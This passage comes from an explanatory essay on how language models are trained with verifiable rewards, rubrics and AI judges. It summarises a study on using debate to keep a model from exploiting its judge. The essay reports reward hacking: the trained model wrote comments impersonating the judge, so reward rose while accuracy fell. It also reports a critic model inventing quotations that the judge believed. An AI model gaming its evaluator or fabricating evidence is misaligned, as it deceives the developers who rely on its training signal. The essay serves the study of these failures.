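Developers can also train a model without asking anyone to rate its outputs. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks each output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a stored solution or running tests on code. This removes the errors raters make because they are tired, rushed or swayed by confident prose. But it only works where a program can check what matters, and OpenAI audited coding benchmarks and found that even there the tests are often faulty.

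Written rubrics like HealthBench's, applied by a language model, extend the idea to tasks without a single right answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the whole answer, with or without a rubric. An AI judge can read everything without fatigue, but a model that trains against the same judge for long enough can learn to produce answers the judge wrongly accepts, as Rentschler and Roberts saw with four AI evaluators.

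Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate prevents this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the version without debate, the judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of times it judged the solution correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, who argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's reward. The researchers used stored answers only to measure the results, not to train the model in either version.

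With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Averaging eight verdicts reduced random error but did not stop the model from exploiting the judge's consistent errors. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the stored answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on the answers, (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6).

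The stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer who trains a model to write legal memos has no answer key, and so can't tell when accuracy has peaked and it's time to stop training. However, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long criticisms. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them, although letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts.

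No people served as judges, and every problem had one right answer. Mathematics probably suits debate unusually well, because a critic can point to a specific step that fails. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective tasks a judge will find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones. They also found that a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned only slowly, even when the training used correct answers. Debate removed some of this judge's exploitable errors but didn't make it as reliable as an answer key.

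### The people behind the rubrics and judges

Outsiders can't tell how much current training still relies on unaided human ratings, because developers don't publish the proportions. The available descriptions suggest that the share is falling but human judgement is still important. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that AI feedback could become a dominant method for tasks without known answers, which implies that it wasn't yet. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say developers use human data in several places, including the examples from which a model first learns to answer, preference data, and labels for training AI judges and aligning them with people.

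An AI judge trained on human ratings can learn the raters' shared mistakes, as a reward model does, and checking its verdicts against those of similar raters won't reveal those mistakes.

Rubrics and tests can turn random human error into systematic error. Suppose each person judging an answer has a 5% chance of forgetting an important requirement. If many people rate answers to the same request, the majority will outvote the few who forget. But if one person writes the rubric for each of 1,000 requests, about 50 rubrics will lack the requirement, and the automatic grader won't check for it in any answer to those requests. Farrow and colleagues found gaps of this kind in HealthBench, whose criteria often failed to penalise a wrong dose.

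One advantage of rubrics and tests over thousands of separate ratings is that someone can inspect and repair them. An expert can spend a day on a rubric that will be used to grade a million answers, which is far longer than anyone could spend on each answer. If a reviewer adds "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" to the tests for the file-opening function, every later answer with the faulty prefix check will fail. But the reviewer still has to think of that path or get it from an AI assistant.
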